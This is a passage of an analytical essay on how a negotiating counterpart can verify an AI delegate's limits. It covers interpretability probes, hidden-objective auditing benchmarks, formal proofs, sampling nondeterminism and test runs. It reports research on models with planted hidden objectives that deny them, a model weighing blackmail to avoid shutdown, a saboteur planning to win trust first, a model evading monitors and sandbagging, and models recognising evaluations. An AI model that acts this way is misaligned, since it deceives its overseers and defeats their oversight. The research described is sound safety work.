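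The supplier must not get the random numbers as well. A copy that runs on the same random numbers as the original would show him which deliveries the delegate is about to inspect, and he would cheat on the others. A principal who commits to odds therefore has to reveal the policy but hide the next action. This is fairly easy with a human inspector, because nobody can copy his state of mind on a particular morning.

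### Programs that work from beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues ask how much one program needs to know about another before the two can cooperate. DUPOC is a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. In their partial version, it gets a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code.

The program works out what it would do against each candidate, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level. Duclaux and colleagues call this level its caution. With caution at 0.8, for example, it cooperates if it assigns an 85% chance that its opponent is a copy of itself and a 15% chance that it is a program that always defects. Unlike the original DUPOC, it can lose by cooperating, since its opponent may be the defector.

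The experiments use the same eight programs as the simulations with readable code. One always cooperates and one always defects. Four run the opponent against simple test programs and decide from the results. The last two are DUPOC and its more generous counterpart CUPOD. Each belief centres on the opponent's true program and gives some weight to similar ones. One version measures similarity by how often two programs act alike, and another by how much of their code matches.

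Transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty that the information removes on average. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.5 means that 1.5 bits are left. For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium:

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
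|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With caution at 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ended there above the threshold. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time.

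In this model, partial visibility is almost useless below a threshold and as useful as full visibility above it. The two columns also show that the kind of information matters as well as the amount. Similar code is the better guide for less cautious programs, and similar behaviour for more cautious ones.

The model avoids Bagwell's problem because its programs are given their beliefs and can't reject them as errors. Those beliefs also always lean towards the truth, whereas a real principal would try to make a bad delegate look like a good one. Under a different assumption about an unsolved question in logic, high transparency still produces cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

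Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly that this cooperation could include collusion, with AI systems that should be checking one another working together against the people relying on them. To prevent that, a designer would want to keep the systems below the threshold.

### When only the strength of the tie is hidden

A counterpart may read the delegate's terms perfectly and still not know how firmly they bind. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) studies this problem for a principal who offers a contract and may later break it. Only she knows how tempted she will be to break it.

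Li's main example is a loan. A borrower offers an interest rate, and an investor decides how much to lend. Each dollar of the loan is worth two dollars to the borrower. She can repay with interest or default, in which case a court gives her assets to the investor. If everyone can see her assets, the terms depend on them:

| Borrower's assets | Interest rate she offers | Loan | Repayment | Her gain |
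|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | 20% | $200,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| $560,000 | 40% | $400,000 | $560,000 | $240,000 |
| $750,000 | 50% | $500,000 | $750,000 | $250,000 |

If the investor can't see the assets, the poorest borrower could make the same 50% offer as the richest, receive $500,000 and default. She would lose only her $240,000 of assets and gain $760,000, so the investor couldn't trust a 50% offer.

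Li shows that the borrowers can't keep sharing an offer on which the rich repay and the poor default, even if the investor lends somewhat less to allow for the risk. A borrower who plans to default cares only about the size of the loan, because she won't pay the interest. A rich borrower can therefore propose a slightly smaller loan at a slightly lower rate, which would be worse for anyone planning to default. An investor who follows this reasoning concludes that the new offer comes from someone who will repay, and he accepts it.

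Every borrower still gets the poorest borrower's terms. The richest gains $160,000 instead of $250,000, even if 99% of borrowers are rich. Under the rule Duclaux and colleagues give their programs, a 99% probability would satisfy any level of caution up to 0.99.

Disclosure therefore helps only if it rules out the worst type. A credit report that raises the chance that a borrower is rich from 90% to 99% changes nothing. A rating that guarantees she has at least $560,000 in assets gets her a $400,000 loan, and the loan is no larger if she has much more. For delegates, this would mean that a certificate has no value to their principals if it shows only that most delegates of a certain kind keep to their limits, but would be valuable if it showed that the principal can't remove the limit.

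This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The two sides deal only once, and the borrower has no way to prove what she owns. The investor must also interpret a surprising offer by asking who could gain from making it, a rule that economists call the Intuitive Criterion. Li acknowledges that this rule selects the equilibrium payoff that every type of principal likes least. In earlier models of long relationships, private information about commitment does affect the contract, because the value of future dealings gives the principal a reason to keep her word. A firm whose AI delegates make thousands of deals under its name is more like the principal in those models than a one-time borrower.

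## What access to a model's weights reveals

The rival in Bagwell's game received a report and knew how often such reports were wrong. A counterpart who receives an AI delegate's weights gets a file of billions of numbers and has to work out for himself what the delegate will do. Suppose the buyer of Schelling's house uses a delegate built on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with about 70 billion weights that anyone can download from its developer, Meta. He gives the seller the whole deployed configuration. The seller wants to know whether the delegate will refuse to pay more than $16,000.

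Anyone investigating a buyer's AI delegate should read its hidden instructions first. If they include "go up to $19,000 if the seller holds out", no further research is necessary. But training can also make a delegate concede in situations that its instructions don't mention, and any such tendency is encoded somewhere in the weights.

### One conversation or all of them

If the buyer denies that his delegate offered $17,000, a seller with the weights, the full input and the random numbers can check by replaying the conversation, allowing for rounding differences between machines.

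Replay shows how the model responds to one input at a time, but a commitment covers every input, including offers the seller hasn't thought of yet. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens, so the seller can't try them all. He can test a sample, but he can't say much about the rest without some idea of how the network arrives at its answers.

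A model's computation is hard to interpret even with access to its weights. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that a network's individual units typically do several seemingly unrelated jobs, partly because the network represents more concepts than it has units. A unit that is active whenever the delegate discusses price limits may also be active when it discusses football.

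### Probes and sparse features

A probe is the simplest tool for looking inside a network. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies, and record its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). They fit a simple formula that separates the two groups and check it on new examples.

A probe detects only the concept its maker chose. It may also pick up information that the network holds but doesn't use, so a probe that detects "$19,000" doesn't show that the delegate would pay it. To build a probe for bluffing, the seller needs examples of the delegate bluffing, and he can't collect those if he doesn't know what makes it bluff.

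Researchers can find sparse features without labelled examples by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Each item is a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it. They can check the name on new texts, or strengthen the feature and see whether the model's output changes as the name suggests.

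In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show how informative and how misleading a feature can be. Following a design by Samuel Marks and co-authors, they trained Llama 3.3 70B to have a hidden objective. The model tries to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that the graders give those recipes higher scores. They also trained it to deny doing this.

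One feature was active when the model used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, habits that an observer would probably have thought unrelated. But in the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who looked up its usual meaning could easily have dismissed the feature, and the researchers are unsure whether it would have led anyone to the objective.

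### Tracing a single answer

Circuit tracing follows the steps between a prompt and an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a replacement model that substitutes readable features for many of the network's own units. For a given prompt, it then graphs which features strengthened or weakened which others, and keeps the most influential ones.

Lindsey and co-authors used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph showed an intermediate step for Texas. Because the graph describes the replacement model, this step was only a hypothesis about the original. They tested it by swapping the Texas features in the original model for California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. No one can test a human lawyer's reasoning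 this way.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement for a small test model chose the same next token as the original about half the time, leaving out prompts where that token was too obvious.

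The graphs also don't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each step. This is a serious gap for the seller, because a graph might show how the delegate uses a remark about curtains but not why it drew on that remark and ignored the price limit. Even a perfect graph would explain only one answer to one prompt.

### Words the model is close to saying

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a method that takes less computation. Let h be the list of activations at one point in the network. Over a thousand ordinary prompts, the researchers measure how a small change in h would change the network's final activations, at that token and at later ones, and average the results into a table J. They then multiply h by J and apply the model's rule for turning final activations into scores for words.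 This gives a ranked list of words that h tends to make the model output, now or later. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

The list can include words that never appear in the model's reply. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before it wrote anything, the lists included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, compared with 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed the activations for words like "fake". So the words reflected something that affected its behaviour, and its replies alone would have made it look better.

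Gurnee and co-authors also tried the lens on the model that Marks and co-authors had built. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lists even on a question like "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in the lists for a version of the model without the hidden objective. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew which two words to count. A seller would have found them among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have had to guess that they mattered.

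The lens gives single tokens with no grammar, so if the list contains "limit", "bluff" and "seller", the delegate may be bluffing, or it may suspect the seller of bluffing. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised behaviour might not involve these words, since the model does much of its routine processing without them. A delegate trained on thousands of negotiations might concede at $19,000 automatically.

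### Reasoning in writing

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A counterpart with the weights can generate this text and read it without any special tools, and it sometimes reveals a motive that isn't apparent from the action.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a model they trained to sabotage Anthropic. In a test conversation, an employee ordered it to release another AI model outside the company, citing a rule that he said gave him emergency powers. The model checked, found no such rule and correctly refused. But in its reasoning, it had considered that refusing might build trust and give it more autonomy for sabotage later. Leskelä worries about agents who stay honest until the stakes are high enough, and this agent left a written record of considering that strategy.

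A model may not always write down its reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a mid-2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. The evidence was fairly reassuring at one point, because OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning.

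OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, is less reassuring. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately fail tests without detection and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

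OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It also found no evidence that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text. These qualifications are important to a developer worried about accidents, but less reassuring to a counterpart in a negotiation, because a principal who wants to bluff has good reason to give the delegate the same instruction. Likewise, a lawyer's private notes are informative mainly when she doesn't expect the other side to read them.

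### Auditors who don't know the answer

Most of these methods look better when the researcher already knows what the model is hiding. For their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and co-authors therefore gave four teams up to three days to find their model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

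This is the best evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The training data included documents about the graders' supposed flaws, so a team with the right suspicion could search for them. If a principal hands over the weights but keeps the training data, a team can't do that search. And with only four teams, differences in skill could partly explain the gap in their results.

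Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can attempt it repeatedly without remembering the answer. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the puzzle in 13% of runs and often became fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The training data search and the interpretability tools were both key to solving the puzzle.

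One puzzle can't show how well auditors do in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

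| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with varied openings from a second AI | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote as if it were the user, with varied prompts from a second AI | 53.2% |
| Replies that had to begin with chosen words, with varied prompts from a second AI | 51.6% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

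The three best tools work by running the network in unusual ways, without using its internals. A commercial chat service may not allow many of these methods, so access to the weights can help even an auditor who never examines the weights themselves.

In one of the hidden behaviours, the model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. A counterpart might similarly fear that a delegate might treat one particular seller differently. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the behaviour. When a tool had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

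Tools that examine a model's internals helped only on the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and their training had explicitly penalised confessions. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

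Some tools did harm by sending the agent after false leads. The change meant to produce honesty, for instance, often made models admit to faults they didn't have. In other cases the agent had good evidence and couldn't interpret it. In a model that cheats by writing code to fit the tests, sparse features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

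The most encouraging result of 2026 came from an easier task. Treutlein and colleagues gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of them saboteurs, and an AI agent that had already produced about 2,100 test conversations. He classified all five correctly within two hours. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and the agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of them. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations and did not show up in the averages.

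Researchers planted all of these hidden behaviours on purpose, which could make them easier to find than ones that arise by accident in ordinary training. But a principal who deliberately plants a concession is doing roughly the same thing, so this limitation may matter less in that case.

### Proofs about networks

A proof could cover inputs that nobody has tried, but there are limits to what anyone can prove about programs in general. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to any non-trivial question about what a program computes. Neither result rules out proofs about particular programs, and the ten-line payment program should be easy to prove correct.

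With neural networks, too, the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed rather than these theorems. A typical language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and can receive only finitely many messages of a given length. In principle someone could check them all, but 10⁵⁰⁰ messages are far too many. (The theorems matter more once a delegate can write and run its own programs.) Guy Katz and co-authors proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists.

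Proofs are still feasible in some useful cases. The same paper proves properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 internal units and takes five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. One proof covers how the network scores the advice to do nothing, for every combination of inputs in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

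Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove something much narrower, such as that tiny changes to one picture won't change its label. Language models use a type of network called a transformer, and proofs about transformers have mostly covered very small ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and co-authors prove minimum accuracies for transformers whose only task is to pick the largest number in a short list. They found that understanding a model's internal workings allows shorter proofs, so progress in interpretability might extend what people can prove, though a model with 70 billion weights is still far beyond current methods.

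Even with a bigger computer, the seller would still have to state what he wants to prove. "Distant and slower" is easy to define when the inputs are distances and speeds. It is much harder to define every message that amounts to asking for more than $16,000, including one that offers the curtains for $3,000. Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that a developer can plant some behaviours in a network that no feasible inspection would find.

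### What the seller could conclude

Suppose the seller believes that 70% of delegates who claim a $16,000 limit would really pay $19,000, and that any such concession is in the weights, not the instructions. As in the earlier example, holding out for $19,000 pays only if the chance of a bluff is above 57%. He audits the delegate and finds nothing. If his audit never accuses an honest delegate, his best response depends on how many bluffs it would expose:

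| Share of bluffs the audit would expose | Chance of a bluff after a clean audit | What the seller should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Hold out for $19,000 |
| 22.2%, as on *AuditBench*'s hardest models | 64% | Hold out for $19,000 |
| 58.0%, as with its best tool | 49% | Take $16,000 |

An honest buyer gains from opening his delegate to an audit only if the audit exposes more than about 43% of bluffs. Some current audits exceed that rate and others fall short, and a buyer who meant to bluff would choose the training that is hardest to audit.

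The seller could probably do better than these rates suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor with more time would probably find more. The seller also has one specific question to answer, which is easier than looking for anything suspicious. But the benchmark's agent got ten guesses, and every model it examined was hiding something, so its results don't show how often an audit would wrongly flag an honest delegate.

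If the seller does find a concession, he can confirm it by rerunning the conversation and watching the delegate agree to $19,000. It then no longer matters whether the tool that gave him the idea was reliable. For now, access to the weights is therefore better for exposing a bluff than for proving a limit. An honest buyer who wants the seller to believe his $16,000 limit is still better off putting it in the payment program.

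## What test runs reveal about a delegate that is random and sensitive to context

A seller who can learn little from the weights of a buyer's delegate can still run a copy of it. He can offer the copy the house for $17,000, read the reply, reset the copy and try again with a different story. He can do this ten thousand times overnight, which he could never do with a human delegate.

The seller can learn only so much from a test run, because the delegate may act at random and do something different on the next one. Small changes in what it reads can also change its behaviour more than anyone would guess.

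### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the delegate refuses to go above $16,000 in 300 independent test runs. If it gave way in 1% of such conversations, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The seller can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs, provided the delegate never gave way.

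| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A trade envoy with thirty comparable negotiations behind her has had a long career, and she is still in the first row.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the stakes. In the house example, holding out for $19,000 pays only if the chance of a concession is above 57%. A delegate that conceded that often would refuse four times in a row only about 3% of the time, so four refusals are enough evidence for the seller to take the $16,000. But if a supplier ships $10 million of goods on a delegate's word and loses all of it when the delegate cheats, the average loss could be $1,000 per deal even after 30,000 runs without cheating.

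For many bargains, then, it's possible to do enough runs, but the percentages apply only to situations like the ones tested. Suppose the delegate never concedes when its memory is empty, but concedes 60% of the time when its memory records that it has just lost two other houses. If 5% of real deals are like that, it concedes in 3% of real deals, three times the limit that 300 runs without a concession seemed to establish. More runs with an empty memory wouldn't reveal this.

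### A robot that cooperates just often enough

Even a perfect measurement of the odds may not help the counterpart. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, describe an owner whose robot asks a lender for $100,000. If she lends it and the robot cooperates, they split a profit of $40,000. If it defects, it keeps her money. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

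| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lender trusts | Lender 20, owner 20 | Lender −100, owner 100 |
| Lender walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without a test, the owner's best choice is to send a robot that defects, so the lender refuses to lend. Suppose the lender can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot, which here means learning the odds that it will cooperate, but not what it will do this time.

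The owner earns more from a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than from one that always cooperates, and the lender still has good reason to trust it. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it earns her 20p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is positive as long as p is above 100/120, or 83.3%. So the owner lowers p to 83.3%, which raises his average earnings from 20 to 33.3. The lender has already spent the $2,000 before she sees the odds, so the cost no longer affects her decision, and she accepts.

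At that point the lender gains nothing from the loan and loses what she paid for the test. So she doesn't test, the owner has no reason to send anything but a defector, and she declines to lend, as before.

Predicting the robot's exact action works much better. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a similar game. Cooperation earns each side 25, defection costs the truster 100 and earns the owner 150, and a simulation costs the truster 7. In one equilibrium, the owner sends a defector 7% of the time, and the truster simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. On average she gains 16.25 and he gains 25, whereas both would get nothing without simulation. Shading doesn't work here because the truster walks away whenever a simulation shows that the robot will defect.

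Learning only the odds can still help the lender if she has an option between full trust and none. In the 2024 paper's second game, she can also make a more protected loan. With that loan, each side earns 10 if the robot cooperates, and she loses only 25 to the owner if it defects. The robot can't tell which kind of loan it has received. If it cooperates with probability p, full trust earns her 120p − 100 on average and partial trust earns her 35p − 25, so she prefers full trust only when p is above 75/85, or 88.2%. The owner wants full trust, so he shades p no lower than that, which leaves her an average gain of about 5.9 before the cost of the test.

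If a test costs $2,000, the payoffs imply an equilibrium in which the owner sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a pure defector otherwise. The lender tests 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. On average, the lender gains about $3,400 and the owner about $17,200.

These results are less discouraging for a lender with a reputation. In both papers the simulating player accepts even a robot that is barely worth trusting, and Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier one that ruling out threats to refuse such robots limits how widely their results apply. A bank that had for years publicly refused every robot below 95% could probably get owners to meet that threshold.

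The negative result also applies beyond loans. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the robot sees the other player's move before acting, learning the odds never creates an equilibrium better for both sides. Many negotiations work this way, since a delegate usually reads an offer before answering it.

Exact prediction can also do harm. In one example, the owner has to keep his profits behind a password. A partner who can predict the robot's exact choices would learn the password and take the money, so the owner refuses to deal with her. If she can learn only the odds of each choice, a random password protects him.

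### Where the randomness comes from

A counterpart who wants to predict the delegate's exact action faces two kinds of randomness. The first is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time.

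In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City".

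The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. A delegate's output can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the same server.

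A tiny difference changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied, but that change then affects the tokens that follow. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared a small Llama model's replies with and without other traffic. The replies usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most had almost nothing more in common. *BlockLock* (2026) reports one test of a small Gemma model split across two chips, in which pairs of repeated runs matched completely 72.4% of the time in batches of two and 21.8% in batches of eight.

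Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then came out identical. The fix also slowed the work down. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

Later versions are faster, but the repeatable mode still slows the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell by 56%, because the slower method applied to all 11. They designed a system that rechecks only the requests that need repeatable answers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026)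 instead keeps the batch at a constant size and raises output by 15% to 324% over the older remedy.

Rounding changes a token's probability only slightly, so a counterpart who is estimating the odds of a concession can probably ignore it. But it matters to a counterpart who needs to predict the exact reply, because rounding could switch a delegate that is almost evenly balanced between "accept" and "decline", just as it changed "Queens" to "New York City".

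### The same payoffs in different words

Sensitivity to context is a bigger problem than randomness, because a delegate can do one thing every time it is tested and the opposite every time in another context.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with the same payoffs as in the examples above (3, 1, 5 and 0). When asked for just an action, the three larger models each cooperated in all 500 rounds, played as ten runs of 50. If the rounds were independent, that would rule out a defection rate above about 0.6%.

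When the three models were asked to reason step by step before choosing, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting. The other two also defected much more often, though their results varied a lot between runs.

The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" affected the models' choices more than the payoffs did. The larger models kept cooperating when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but they no longer cooperated reliably when the two actions had neutral labels. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral wording, no model cooperated consistently in any dilemma. A seller who tests a buyer's delegate can't know in advance which of his own words will influence it as "Cooperate" influenced these models.

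Other measurements also show that models' choices depend on how a game is presented. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and the related game of Chicken, adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories raised the share of Nash equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points across 14 models. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the vast majority of the models defected. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends instead of business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points. That figure is less certain because it is reconstructed from other researchers' published rates, not measured in new experiments. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites earlier work that found the language of the prompt sometimes matters about as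 much as the choice of model.

Not every rewording has such an effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on games in which players contribute to a shared fund, recast the rules as a story about a community project. Llama-3.3-70B remained highly cooperative, and OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still tended to free-ride. These results suggest that some models have tendencies that persist when the wording changes, but the evidence is weak because the researchers ran the story version only once.

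### Instructions and memory the counterpart can't see

A counterpart can at least choose his own words. He has no control over the instructions that the principal gives the delegate privately.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied agents built on Google's Gemini Pro in a version of the duopoly and in a game where agents bid for shares of a network. No agent could see another's instructions. Agents instructed to maximise only the current round's profit settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents given an explanation of how everyone could gain by bidding less, and a suggestion to match low bids and punish high ones, came close to the best joint outcome. In the two-player bidding game, each agent earns 0.50 if both bid the equilibrium amount of 0.5, and 0.90 if both bid 0.1.

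The model was the same in both cases, so a rival who rented Gemini Pro and tested it under his own instructions would have learned little about what it would do under someone else's. The researchers also found that their agents gave less weight to the joint outcome as the last round approached, so a test that stopped early would miss the least cooperative rounds.

Memory can have an even larger effect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven open models play four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 20.6% when it saw the last 80.

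The other ten combinations stayed at 95% cooperation or more at every length. Where cooperation fell, the researchers replaced the real history with invented records of cooperation and kept the prompt the same length, and much of the cooperation came back. This suggests that the content of the delegate's memory matters as well as its length. Tests that always begin with a blank or friendly history would therefore overestimate how cooperative such a delegate is after months of mixed dealings.

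People are sensitive to context too. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Most people could guess the direction of this difference, because it makes sense to be kinder to someone you will meet again. Several of the language models kept cooperating in both conditions.

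### Delegates that recognise a test

In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell whether it is in a simulation or can't react to being in one. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because the test is part of the context that the delegate may respond to.

In the 2025 study *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and co-authors asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Both did better when the transcripts showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when they showed an ordinary chat, which is a problem for anyone who tests delegates.

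Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how a model behaves. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. The model said it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated auditor. The blackmail experiment with the same model is consistent with this, since the model attempted blackmail only when researchers suppressed the activations for words like "fake".

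Such effects make clean runs weaker evidence. If the delegate recognises half the tests and always behaves well in those, 300 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 150, and the plausible failure rate doubles to about 2%. If it recognises all the tests, the clean runs provide no evidence. A principal could also cause this deliberately by telling the delegate to refuse everything above $16,000 whenever a conversation looks like a rehearsal.

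Most of this evidence comes from safety tests with rather theatrical plots, and a fake offer on a house is much harder to spot. A seller could make it even harder to spot by copying his tests from real correspondence. Either way, he is better placed than someone who sounds out a lawyer, because the lawyer always recognises the test.

### Why the test can't include the whole context

Suppose the buyer is honest and gives the seller a copy of the whole deployed configuration on Monday, for a negotiation on Friday. By Friday the delegate may have added two more viewings to its memory, received a message from the buyer about his mortgage and looked up that morning's house prices, none of which existed on Monday. The seller also doesn't know what he will say on Friday, since that depends on how the delegate answers him.

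Most buyers would withhold some information from the seller. The instructions may contain the buyer's highest price, and a delegate that works for many clients may also remember their private business. The seller could guess at the missing information, but his tests would then show how the delegate behaves given those guesses.

The buyer could instead make the context smaller. Suppose the delegate has fixed instructions and no memory, and receives only a price in whole dollars between $12,000 and $20,000. That leaves 8,001 possible inputs, so the seller can test each one 300 times with about 2.4 million short runs. But a delegate that reads only a price can't discuss the curtains or the date of the sale, and the ten-line payment program could enforce the limit at less expense.

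### Shared seeds and complete logs

Optimists reply that engineering can solve both problems. The software generates its random draws from a starting number called a seed, so a counterpart who has the seed can reproduce them. If the delegate also logs everything it reads, the counterpart can reproduce the context too.

LMSYS's repeatable mode lets users set a seed for each request, so the same input and seed always give the same reply, even at temperatures above 0. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their system, but it holds only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and how the model is split between chips all stay the same.

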